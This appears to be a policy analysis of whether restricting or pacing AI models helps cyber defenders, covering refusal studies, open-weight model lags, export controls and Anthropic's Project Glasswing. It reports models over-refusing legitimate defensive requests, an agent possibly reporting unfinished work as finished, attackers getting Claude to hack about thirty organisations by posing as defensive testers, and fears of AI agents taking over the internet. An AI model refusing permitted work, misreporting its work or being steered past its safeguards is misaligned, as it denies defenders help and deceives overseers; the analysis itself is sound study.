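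The best-known evidence for independent discovery is that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which makes it unlikely that either success was a fluke. But both companies have similar models, vast computing power and many strong mathematicians, so their success is weaker evidence about what groups without these advantages could find. If both have now stopped, a repeat discovery by either would not endanger anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider what the whole field should do applies to companies that follow the same rule, while the argument that someone else will find the same weaknesses is strongest for companies that will not follow it.

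Estimates of how far such outsiders lag behind are rough. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects Chinese open-weight models to make the discoveries six to nine months after the leading American laboratories could have, but Mowshowitz himself expects a lag closer to 12 months. If the pause began in October 2026, a 12-month lag would end in October 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI should have migrated by then, but the US government's pilot project might still be running, and the government's deadlines for important systems would be years away. On these estimates, a halt would protect the organisations that migrate fastest but do little for the rest.

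Neither estimate comes from a measurement, and breaking encryption may take more computing power than most rivals have. The historical evidence is also mixed. A mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised a method equivalent to RSA in 1973, and academics reinvented it independently in 1977, but differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for more than a decade. Both examples date from when few people worked on these problems. Capable AI models probably make such secrets harder to keep, but nobody knows by how much.

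Anthropic and OpenAI could provide better evidence, without publishing their methods, by revealing whether they found the same weakness. If they did, others would probably find it too once they had similar models, and it would not stay secret for long. If they found different weaknesses, each might stay secret longer, but attackers would probably have many more to discover.

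## Do restrictions bind defenders more than attackers?

Attackers can avoid a restriction on AI models by switching to a model it does not cover, while defenders who obey the rules lose help they were using. The best open-weight models are now about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and developers of closed models control who can use them. Restrictions on closed models therefore still hold attackers back, but not for long. Whether these restrictions do more good than harm depends largely on which defenders keep their access.

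### How much more must attackers lose?

Suppose a rule takes away 30% of attackers' capability and 10% of defenders'. The ratio of attackers' to defenders' capability falls by 22%. If the losses are the other way round, the ratio rises by 29%. In general, if attackers lose a share x of their capability and defenders lose a share y, the rule multiplies the ratio by

(1 − x) / (1 − y)

A restriction helps only if it reduces attackers' capability more than defenders'.

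The 100-flaw program from earlier gives a more exact condition. If each side finds any given flaw with chance p, and defenders repair what they find, a small restriction reduces the number of flaws only attackers know if

attackers' loss > defenders' loss × p / (1 − p)

with both losses in percentage points. At p = 0.5 attackers must lose more than defenders do. At p = 0.8 they must lose more than four times as much, while at p = 0.2 the restriction helps even if defenders lose three times as much as attackers. As models get better at finding flaws, a restriction has to be more selective to do any good.

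### Refusals that stop defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate defenders. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The study covers three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. Claude refused most often (19.5%) and Llama least often (6.6%).

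| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement that the user is authorised | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests containing attack vocabulary 2.72 times as often as other requests. They also refused more often when users said they were authorised, and removing those statements from the same requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make false ones.

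The comparison of vocabularies is less clear, because the two groups of requests may also have asked for different things. The rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained attack vocabulary and that nearly nine in ten refused requests did not, so teaching models to ignore those words would solve little of the problem. Campbell and colleagues also found that the meaning of a whole request predicted refusals much better than particular words did.

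The researchers describe their refusal rates as upper bounds because the software that counted refusals marked 50% of a sample of 200 responses, while human readers marked 35%. But the software's 80% agreement with the readers implies that it also missed about five refusals, alongside about 35 false alarms. It marked a much smaller share of responses in the full data. If the same proportions of marked and unmarked responses were wrong there, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel and the true overall rate would still be about 12%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five missed refusals.

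The study tested no attackers, so it does not show that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers. Campbell and colleagues plausibly argue that attackers can avoid refusals by switching tools, but they did not measure how much capability attackers lose by doing so. They also don't report whether refusals affected the teams' results. A student who gets a refusal can ask again or do the task by hand, so some refusals may delay the work by only a few minutes. An autonomous defensive agent might instead leave a system exposed and report the job as finished, though the study tested no agents.

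Newer models may behave differently, but there is little evidence either way. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to judge how harmful 450 AI responses were. Its content filter blocked 51 of them, mostly about explosives. The researchers had standard access rather than the elevated access available for security research.

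The main solution to the problem of refusals is to give vetted users elevated access. Anyone can claim in a prompt to be authorised, so the claim alone is weak evidence, but a provider can check a customer's identity and employer before relaxing the filters. OpenAI relied on this kind of vetting when it initially limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

Vetting does not help when a provider blocks a subject for everyone. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in December 2026 it would stop all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Taken literally, the ban covers cryptographers who look for weaknesses in new standards before organisations adopt them. Attackers also lose Claude’s help, but they can look for similar help in models that Anthropic does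 not control.

### Substitutes a few months behind

In June 2026, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Srsly Risky Biz, pointed to the rapid improvement of free, open models. It argued that who may use Claude Mythos Preview matters little if attackers will soon have an equivalent. The strength of this argument depends on how far open models lag behind Mythos Preview.

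AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. To measure the gap, AISI finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counts the months between their releases (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Its newest estimate, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is that the gap has "broadly held".

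Epoch AI estimates a slightly longer lag, based on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on this index, between two OpenAI models from March and April. They counted back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. The lag between release dates, which is what AISI measures, is four to five months, so the two organisations largely agree.

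| Estimate | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4–5 |
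| AISI, December, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 |

Martin reports that in the December comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, either model could be considerably better than the other. Neither broke into Zero Energy, the range that both of OpenAI's Astra models had already solved, so the best closed models were still well ahead.

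A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models at writing exploits for 41 known flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, never achieved the most serious kind of result, whereas the leading closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. An attacker who needed that result would have gained little from switching to Kimi K3.

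But many attacks do not need the best model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Switching models may even save attackers money. In AISI's July tests, a full attempt on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model in the comparison. In December, each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

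Restricting access to a model can work only until other models catch up. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. By that account, Mythos Preview's chosen users had a head start of about five months. The paper was written for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, so the head start may have lasted a little longer. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

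Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's test models broke into in July, has defended itself with one, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, the non-profit SaferAI counters that attackers adapt to new models faster than defenders do. The article also reports that the US government's voluntary review of new models covers closed models but not open ones. If such a review delays a closed model by a month, defenders wait longer for it, while the open models that attackers can use instead arrive as fast as before.

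### Tools and expertise

An attacker also needs software that selects what a model looks at, runs its suggestions and checks whether they work. Riegler and colleagues tested how much this software matters, using a model small enough to run on a laptop and a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws. With tools they had built for the task, the system found all nine in about four minutes. Without those tools, the model pointed to two of the faulty lines but couldn't trigger any of the flaws.

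Conventional analysis software did almost all of the successful system's work, and the researchers had refined their tools against these same nine flaws. The experiment is therefore good evidence that testing a model with its tools can reveal little about the model itself, but only weak evidence that a small model with good tools can replace a large one on real software.

Riegler and colleagues also describe a separate project, AgentFlow, that is more relevant to that question. The same model completed between 20% and 80% of tasks, depending on the tools around it. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten unknown flaws in a widely used browser, though this took seven days on a cluster of 192 AI chips. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient.

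One reply is that most attackers could not build such tools, so taking away the best model leaves them with very little. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but answer that policy mainly targets states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that tools become easy to obtain once someone publishes them. The attacks of autumn 2026 support the second point, since the attackers combined ready-made security-testing software with cheap open-weight models. Attackers' lack of skill therefore protects best against kinds of attack that nobody has yet packaged for others to use.

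Another reply is that even partial friction reduces the number of attacks. If attackers can make only a fixed number of attempts, a substitute model that succeeds half as often halves the number of break-ins. The effect is smaller if attempts are cheap and attackers can easily make more. In the earlier ransomware example, where each attempt costs $200, halving the chance of success raises the smallest ransom worth pursuing from $2,000 to $4,000, which most businesses could still pay. A restriction that forced attackers back to manual work would return that threshold to $50,000. Friction therefore prevents far more attacks when it takes away automation than when it makes attackers use a slightly worse model.

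### Defenders in the wrong country

Some restrictions depend on users' nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even one living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Legal commentators described this as the first use of export controls on access to a running model, rather than on chip shipments or transfers of a model's parameters.

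The order reportedly followed the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws found this way were fairly simple and that other public models could find them too. If so, the order barely limited attackers but took a great deal from defenders who used the models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Riegler and colleagues also point out that there was no agreed way to measure how much the discovery added to what attackers could already do.

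Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such controls especially harm countries without leading AI companies. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China, so defenders elsewhere depend on foreign governments' decisions. Attackers can download open-weight models or use commercial accounts under false pretences. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got Claude to attack about thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive testing. A country could therefore lose access to the best models for its defence while its attackers keep models nearly as good.

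The paper does not estimate the damage this caused in June. International access to Fable returned after 19 days, and no break-in is known to have resulted from its absence. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings, and that defenders do not need the best model to sort logs, review code or decide which patches to install first. The harm to excluded countries is probably still small, but it would grow if defenders came to need the best models to find flaws before attackers do.

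These countries can run open-weight models themselves, but doing so is expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough computing capacity for a government and its critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Attackers need hardware too. Few criminals own 64 such chips, so most would have to rent them from cloud companies, which can monitor and limit their use. Some control over large models therefore remains even after anyone can download them.

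Sceptics of export controls say the controls always leak, as those on encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that even if a control fails in the end, "it fails slowly", and defenders who obey it suffer in the meantime. But attackers without a good substitute suffer too, so slow failure doesn't show which side loses more.

The imbalance would be greater if a government restricted open-weight models that are already public. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese ones. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies responded that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, while OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly argued the other side. A ban would bind companies that obey American law, but it would do little to stop criminals from using the models, because they could keep their copies. It might still be justified if the models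 had hidden weaknesses that endangered the companies using them.

### Giving access back

Governments and companies can reduce the burden on defenders by restoring their access. Two weeks after the June order, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to plan ahead so that allied countries' security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders keep their access when others lose it.

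An example with invented numbers shows how many defenders such a scheme has to reach. Suppose the best available substitute is 80% as capable as the restricted model, and attackers who cannot switch to it lose all their AI capability. Suppose also that only half of the defenders without access can switch, because the rest lack the staff or their employers forbid it.

| Attackers who can switch | Defenders who keep access | Attackers' loss | Defenders' loss |
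|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 28% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% | 28% | 30% |
| 90% | 80% | 28% | 12% |
| 50% | None | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 30% |

If 90% of attackers can switch, the restriction hinders attackers more than defenders only if more than 53% of defenders keep their access. If only half of attackers can switch, any amount of vetted access for defenders is enough to make the restriction hinder attackers more. No study has measured what share of attackers can switch or what share of defenders keep their access. The evidence on skill suggests that many less skilled attackers can't switch on their own, but shared tools are probably raising the number who can.

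The answer also changes as substitutes improve. Once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, attackers who can switch lose nothing. In the 90% case, the attackers' overall loss then falls to 10%, and more than 80% of defenders must keep their access for the restriction to help. A restriction that helps at first could therefore become harmful within a few months, which is a good reason to review it whenever a new open-weight model matches the restricted one.

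Some defenders also protect many more people than others. Vetting a few large software makers helps everyone who installs their updates. But a small hospital that has to find mistakes in its own settings needs either access itself or a vetted security firm to do the work.

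## Does giving defenders a new model first help them?

Some developers go beyond vetting and give defenders access to a new model first. This has helped large software makers find and disclose many more flaws, but there is no clear evidence yet that it has reduced attacks. How much it can help depends on how long the defenders' lead lasts and how much they fix in that time.

### A race between two pipelines

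In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model early access as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by deciding when each side gets its new model. The defender and the attacker then compete over the same flaws in up to 48 weekly rounds.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Each side attempts one step a week. Releasing a tested patch always succeeds, while the chance of success at every other step depends on the AI model that side has.

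Users then install the patch at a fixed pace, which better AI does not change. Coverage grows by 11 percentage points a week and is complete after about nine weeks, a rate chosen to match a published average of 63 days. An attack does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and 0.4 units if 60% of users have.

The laboratory can choose between three policies:

- public release, which gives both sides the new model at once;
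- defender-first access, which gives it to the defender now and to the attacker after a chosen number of weeks;
- an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model for all 48 weeks.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards. They work out the best moves in the last week for every possible position, use the results to find the best moves in the week before, and continue to the start. They repeat this for each policy and each possible head start, and pick the one with the highest payoff:

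laboratory's payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay per week × weeks of delay

Welfare is a negative number, made up of the damage from attacks and a small cost for each step the defender takes.

The defender gains from having a better model than the attacker, but hardly at all from progress that both sides share. If both sides move from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Claude Mythos Preview, the attack frequency (apparently the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes) rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Patches also arrive sooner, so the defender's welfare still rises slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack frequency is only 0.26 and the defender's welfare is −9.47.

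The estimated chances of success for each weekly attempt show how the gap works.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. By the same calculation, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks to release a patch for a single flaw. An attacker with the same model who doesn't wait for the patch needs only 7 weeks to write an exploit, so the exploit is ready three weeks before the patch. An attacker with Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so the exploit is ready a week and a half after the patch.

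Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage under public release to the defender's longer pipeline, but pipeline length can't be the whole explanation. With their figures for GPT-4o, a defender would need about 35 weeks and an attacker about 39, so the defender would finish first despite the extra steps. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold, from 4% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rises about three and a half times, from 9% to 31%. The result depends heavily on these estimates, in which newer models improve faster at attack than at defence.

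These chances are estimates from a panel of five security experts, all played by one language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and all given the same test results. Nobody has measured the actual chances. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates by about as much as the panel's answers differed, defender-first access remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations. But the five roles probably share the model's mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

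### Where the figure of 168 days comes from

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders in the model is 24 weeks. It lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and gives over 90% of the welfare gain from a gap that apparently lasts the full 48 weeks. The length makes some sense, since a patch in the example above takes about 10 weeks to write and release and another nine to install.

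The figure is for two flaws, and with only one, the best head start is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues model at most three flaws, because the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of flaws. Mythos Preview found thousands. They also assume one attempted step a week, but a real organisation can run many agents at once. The best head start also depends on the cost of delay, for which there are no public data. Landolt and colleagues chose a cost at which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum.

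Two further assumptions matter for real programmes. The paper's model has a single defender, who either has the new AI model or does not, so it does not capture the difference between a software maker with early access and a hospital without it. It also assumes that the attacker cannot get an equally good AI model elsewhere during the head start. The paper's model is reasonable evidence that a capability gap can help, but the 168-day figure is little more than an illustration.

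### What Project Glasswing changed

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, though many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. They could use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

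In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London uses the launch to estimate the effect of early access. The main comparison is between 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. It covers the six months on either side of the launch. Mosk compares growth rates, so if disclosures had tripled at the Glasswing firms and risen by half at the Chinese ones, the method would attribute a doubling to the programme. A second comparison uses 26 large firms from other countries, such as Intel and Adobe, but ends in May because some of them may have gained access in June.

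| Change at Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 other large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | +120% | +40% |
| Share exploited within one month | −65% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | −66% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed (zero-days) | −71% | −61% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few cases | No clear change |

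The additional flaws included serious ones, as the number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that automatic tests can't confirm increased about as much as flaws that they can. The additional flaws also seem to be new discoveries rather than a backlog, because the median time between registering a flaw and disclosing it fell from 75 days to 22.

It is harder to say how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. The firms' own teams found about 4 of the disclosed flaws per firm each month before the launch and 32 after it, which is strong evidence that the model helped. But reports from outside the firms rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms. Some of the outside finders may have worked for other partners, but most independent researchers had no access to the model, so publicly available AI tools probably contributed too. Chinese firms also lacked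 Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Adjusting for that lowers Mosk's estimate of the effect of Mythos Preview from 120% to about 63%, although the adjustment may also remove some of the partners' early work with Mythos Preview in March.

The 40% estimate could be too low for a different reason. At the launch, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. Oracle is one of the 26 firms in the comparison group, yet Anthropic reported in its May update on the programme that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. If Oracle and others in the group already had the model, the comparison understates the effect of having it.

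Early access also affected researchers outside the programme, who earn money by reporting flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Part of the benefit may therefore have reached firms without the model. However, for researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code, the decline amounts to only about one flaw every two years, and some of it may continue an earlier trend.

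### Fewer attacks, or only more flaws?

The share of zero-days can fall without any reduction in attacks, so the 71% fall is not necessarily a large defensive success. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws in one year, and attackers are already using 14 of them. The next year it discloses 2,200, and attackers are again already using 14. The share falls from 1.4% to 0.6%, even though attackers are using as many flaws as before.

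Mosk concludes that this kind of dilution explains the result, because the number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. When a firm searches its own code, it mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, whereas many zero-days become public because somebody detected an attack. Adding many flaws found through such searches therefore lowers the exploited share almost automatically.

The number of zero-days may still have fallen. The best estimate is a 29% fall at the Glasswing firms relative to the 26 large firms, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 73% fall to an 84% rise. The Glasswing firms together have only about four zero-days a month, so six months is too short to detect even a substantial change. Before the launch, attackers had also probably prepared most of the exploits they used in those six months.

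Another reason to wait for more data is that much of the benefit of early access should appear only after attackers catch up. Early access is meant to remove flaws before attackers have models good enough to find them. By repairing a flaw in May, Microsoft may have prevented an attack in November, a benefit that six months of data cannot capture.

The results so far weaken one argument against the programme, that disclosing so many flaws would cause a surge in attacks. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 large firms, but the number that attackers used within three months did not clearly rise. Mosk's data rule out a doubling but not a moderate increase.

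### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose the partners because their software is important, so they differ from the comparison firms in many ways. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, while the largest Chinese technology firms disclosed five. The method removes constant differences in size, but it would mislead if the partners' disclosures would have grown faster even without early access. Mosk finds no divergence between the two groups in the months before early access, and no effect when the same test uses a made-up launch date a year earlier.

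A change in Chinese disclosure rules could also have made the programme look more effective than it was. Since 2021, Chinese firms have had to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, and the rules limit what anyone may share abroad. If the government had tightened these rules after the launch, Chinese disclosures would have fallen. They rose from 157 a month to 193, and independent organisations continued to publish about the same share of them. Mosk cannot rule out that the government held back flaws that never reached a public database.

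Exploitation is even harder to compare than disclosure. The median time from disclosure to the first evidence of an attack is zero days for exploited flaws at Glasswing firms and 175 days for those at Chinese firms. Attackers are known to have used only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, so the 26 large firms are the better comparison group for studying attacks.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Mosk does not observe whether anyone installed the patches. Software makers repaired reported flaws about as quickly as before, and Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to pass on a fix. But the number of patches grew so much that security teams may now take longer to install each one, which would reduce the benefit to defenders. The delay could matter a great deal, because the attacker in *The Oracle's Gambit* gets up to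 54% of its exploits from released patches when installation is slow, but almost none when everyone installs them within about two weeks.

### The backlog in open-source software

Mosk studies mostly large firms with their own security teams. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and the results there look much worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4%.

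VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the fixes with all 37,966 findings in the ledger. That comparison is unfair, because no person had checked most of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that by early October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The trend is more worrying than the total, because Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September while the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15.

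Anthropic's own figures are somewhat better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November the company had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or 12%. The total is almost the same as VulnCheck's, so the two counts probably differ mainly in what qualifies as a fix. In May the share was 6%, according to Anthropic dashboard figures quoted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. By any of these counts, maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws they knew about.

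These figures are consistent with Mosk's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. It also leaves out other benefits, such as Mythos Preview helping a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The most likely explanation is that early access worked well for firms that could check and fix what the model found, and much less well for projects that lacked the staff to do so.

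More searching would not solve this. VulnCheck argues that Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. A programme by the security company Trail of Bits that supplies patches as well as reports has done better. By August, maintainers had received 2,036 reports and accepted 466 fixes, equal to 23% of the reports. The programme's 70 projects may have been easier to help, but sending a patch with the report saves maintainers some of the work they have least time for.

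### How long did the lead last?

By one measure, Mythos Preview's lead lasted 16 days, from the Glasswing announcement to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that anyone could already use it. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) also points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user.

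Later tests put Mythos Preview further ahead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second network that no model had completed before.

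The gap is clearer on ExploitBench, which tests how far models get in writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the attack goals, GPT-5.5 40.7%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, 21.4%. These results are compatible with AISI's first judgement, because both leading models solved nearly all of AISI's longest individual tasks, which were therefore too easy to separate them, while writing exploits is hard enough to do so. This lead did not last long, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models in the July tests averaged about 76%, though some of them may not have been available to everyone.

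A comparable model also helps attackers less if they cannot use it freely. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricts high-risk hacking requests, and OpenAI offers a less restricted version only to vetted professionals. Defenders' lead over attackers who could not get around these safeguards lasted until August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
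| Comparable rival model with safeguards | 23 April | 16 |
| Open-weight model close to Mythos Preview | August | 116–146 |
| End of the best head start in *The Oracle's Gambit* | 22 September | 168 |

The partners' private use in March adds several weeks to each figure, so the real lead over attackers who needed an open-weight model was fairly close to 168 days. That falls within the four to seven months by which open-weight models usually lag closed ones, a period AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare.

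The partners' lead over attackers who could get around OpenAI's safeguards, such as some governments, was far shorter than the 63 days that *The Oracle's Gambit* allows for installing patches alone. Even if the partners had found and patched every flaw on the first day, many of their customers would still have been exposed when GPT-5.5 came out. Anthropic could not have prevented this by keeping Mythos Preview private for longer, because a long head start against the most capable attackers would require rival developers to delay their models too.

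### Who should get the model first?

Early access helps most when it goes to makers who can repair flaws quickly and deliver the fixes automatically, because installing patches takes up part of the head start. If a head start lasts 168 days and users need 63 days to install a patch, the maker has to release it by day 105. For Glasswing, that was 21 July. Microsoft disclosed about 178 flaws a month in April and May and 592 a month from June to September, so many of its patches probably came too late for customers who install them at an average pace. Makers of products that update themselves, such as Google's Chrome browser, have much more time to release patches.

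Policy researchers call arrangements that deliberately favour defenders "differential access". They propose making less dangerous capabilities widely available, limiting stronger ones to vetted users, and reserving the most dangerous for a few trusted defenders. They also suggest choosing defenders by how many people depend on them and how well they can use and protect the model. Large software and cloud companies do well on both criteria, which supports Anthropic's choice of launch partners.

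Many people also depend on hospitals, but a hospital that cannot run the model safely would need a vetted firm to run it for them. Many independent researchers have the skills to use the model, but few people depend on them directly. Giving vetted researchers monitored access could still be worthwhile, because they examine code that the large firms do not. The researchers in Mosk's study moved to such code without access to Mythos Preview, and would probably have found more there with it.

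Each additional organisation with access also makes it more likely that an attacker gains access. Suppose each organisation has a 0.2% chance per month of letting an attacker use its account. Over 168 days, the chance that at least one of 13 organisations does so is about 13%. With 163 organisations, it is about 83%. This is less serious than the theft of the model itself because the developer can close a stolen account, but it can do so only if it notices the theft. Wider access therefore needs better monitoring, and it makes sense to start with a small group and expand it as the lead shrinks.

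Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme in October and created three tiers of access. More defenders can now search for flaws, but many open-source maintainers would probably gain more from people who check reports and write patches than from access to another model.

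## Would slower AI progress help defenders?

A general slowdown would hold back the most capable AI models for everyone, whereas early access helps only chosen defenders. A slowdown would probably help defenders in the long run if attackers slowed down too and if much defensive work needs time more than better models. But defenders would lose improvements immediately, while attackers were still catching up with existing models, so the first year or two could be worse than with no slowdown.

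### The case for slowing down

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argues in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that attackers have the advantage in computer security, biology and technologies not yet invented. Its reasons are that patches can take months to reach users, viruses copy themselves while vaccines need factories, and nobody can prepare for an unknown weapon. It makes an exception for faked recordings, because digital signatures could show which recordings are genuine. The group's conclusion is "let’s not build this technology in the first place".

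Attackers would keep their existing models during a pause. A pause would therefore help defenders only if further progress would help attackers more, or if defenders would use the time for work that doesn't depend on better models. PauseAI's points about patches and vaccines support the second possibility.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI progress without halting it, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt at a global agreement. Companies would still train new models but would take enough time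 to make each one safe.

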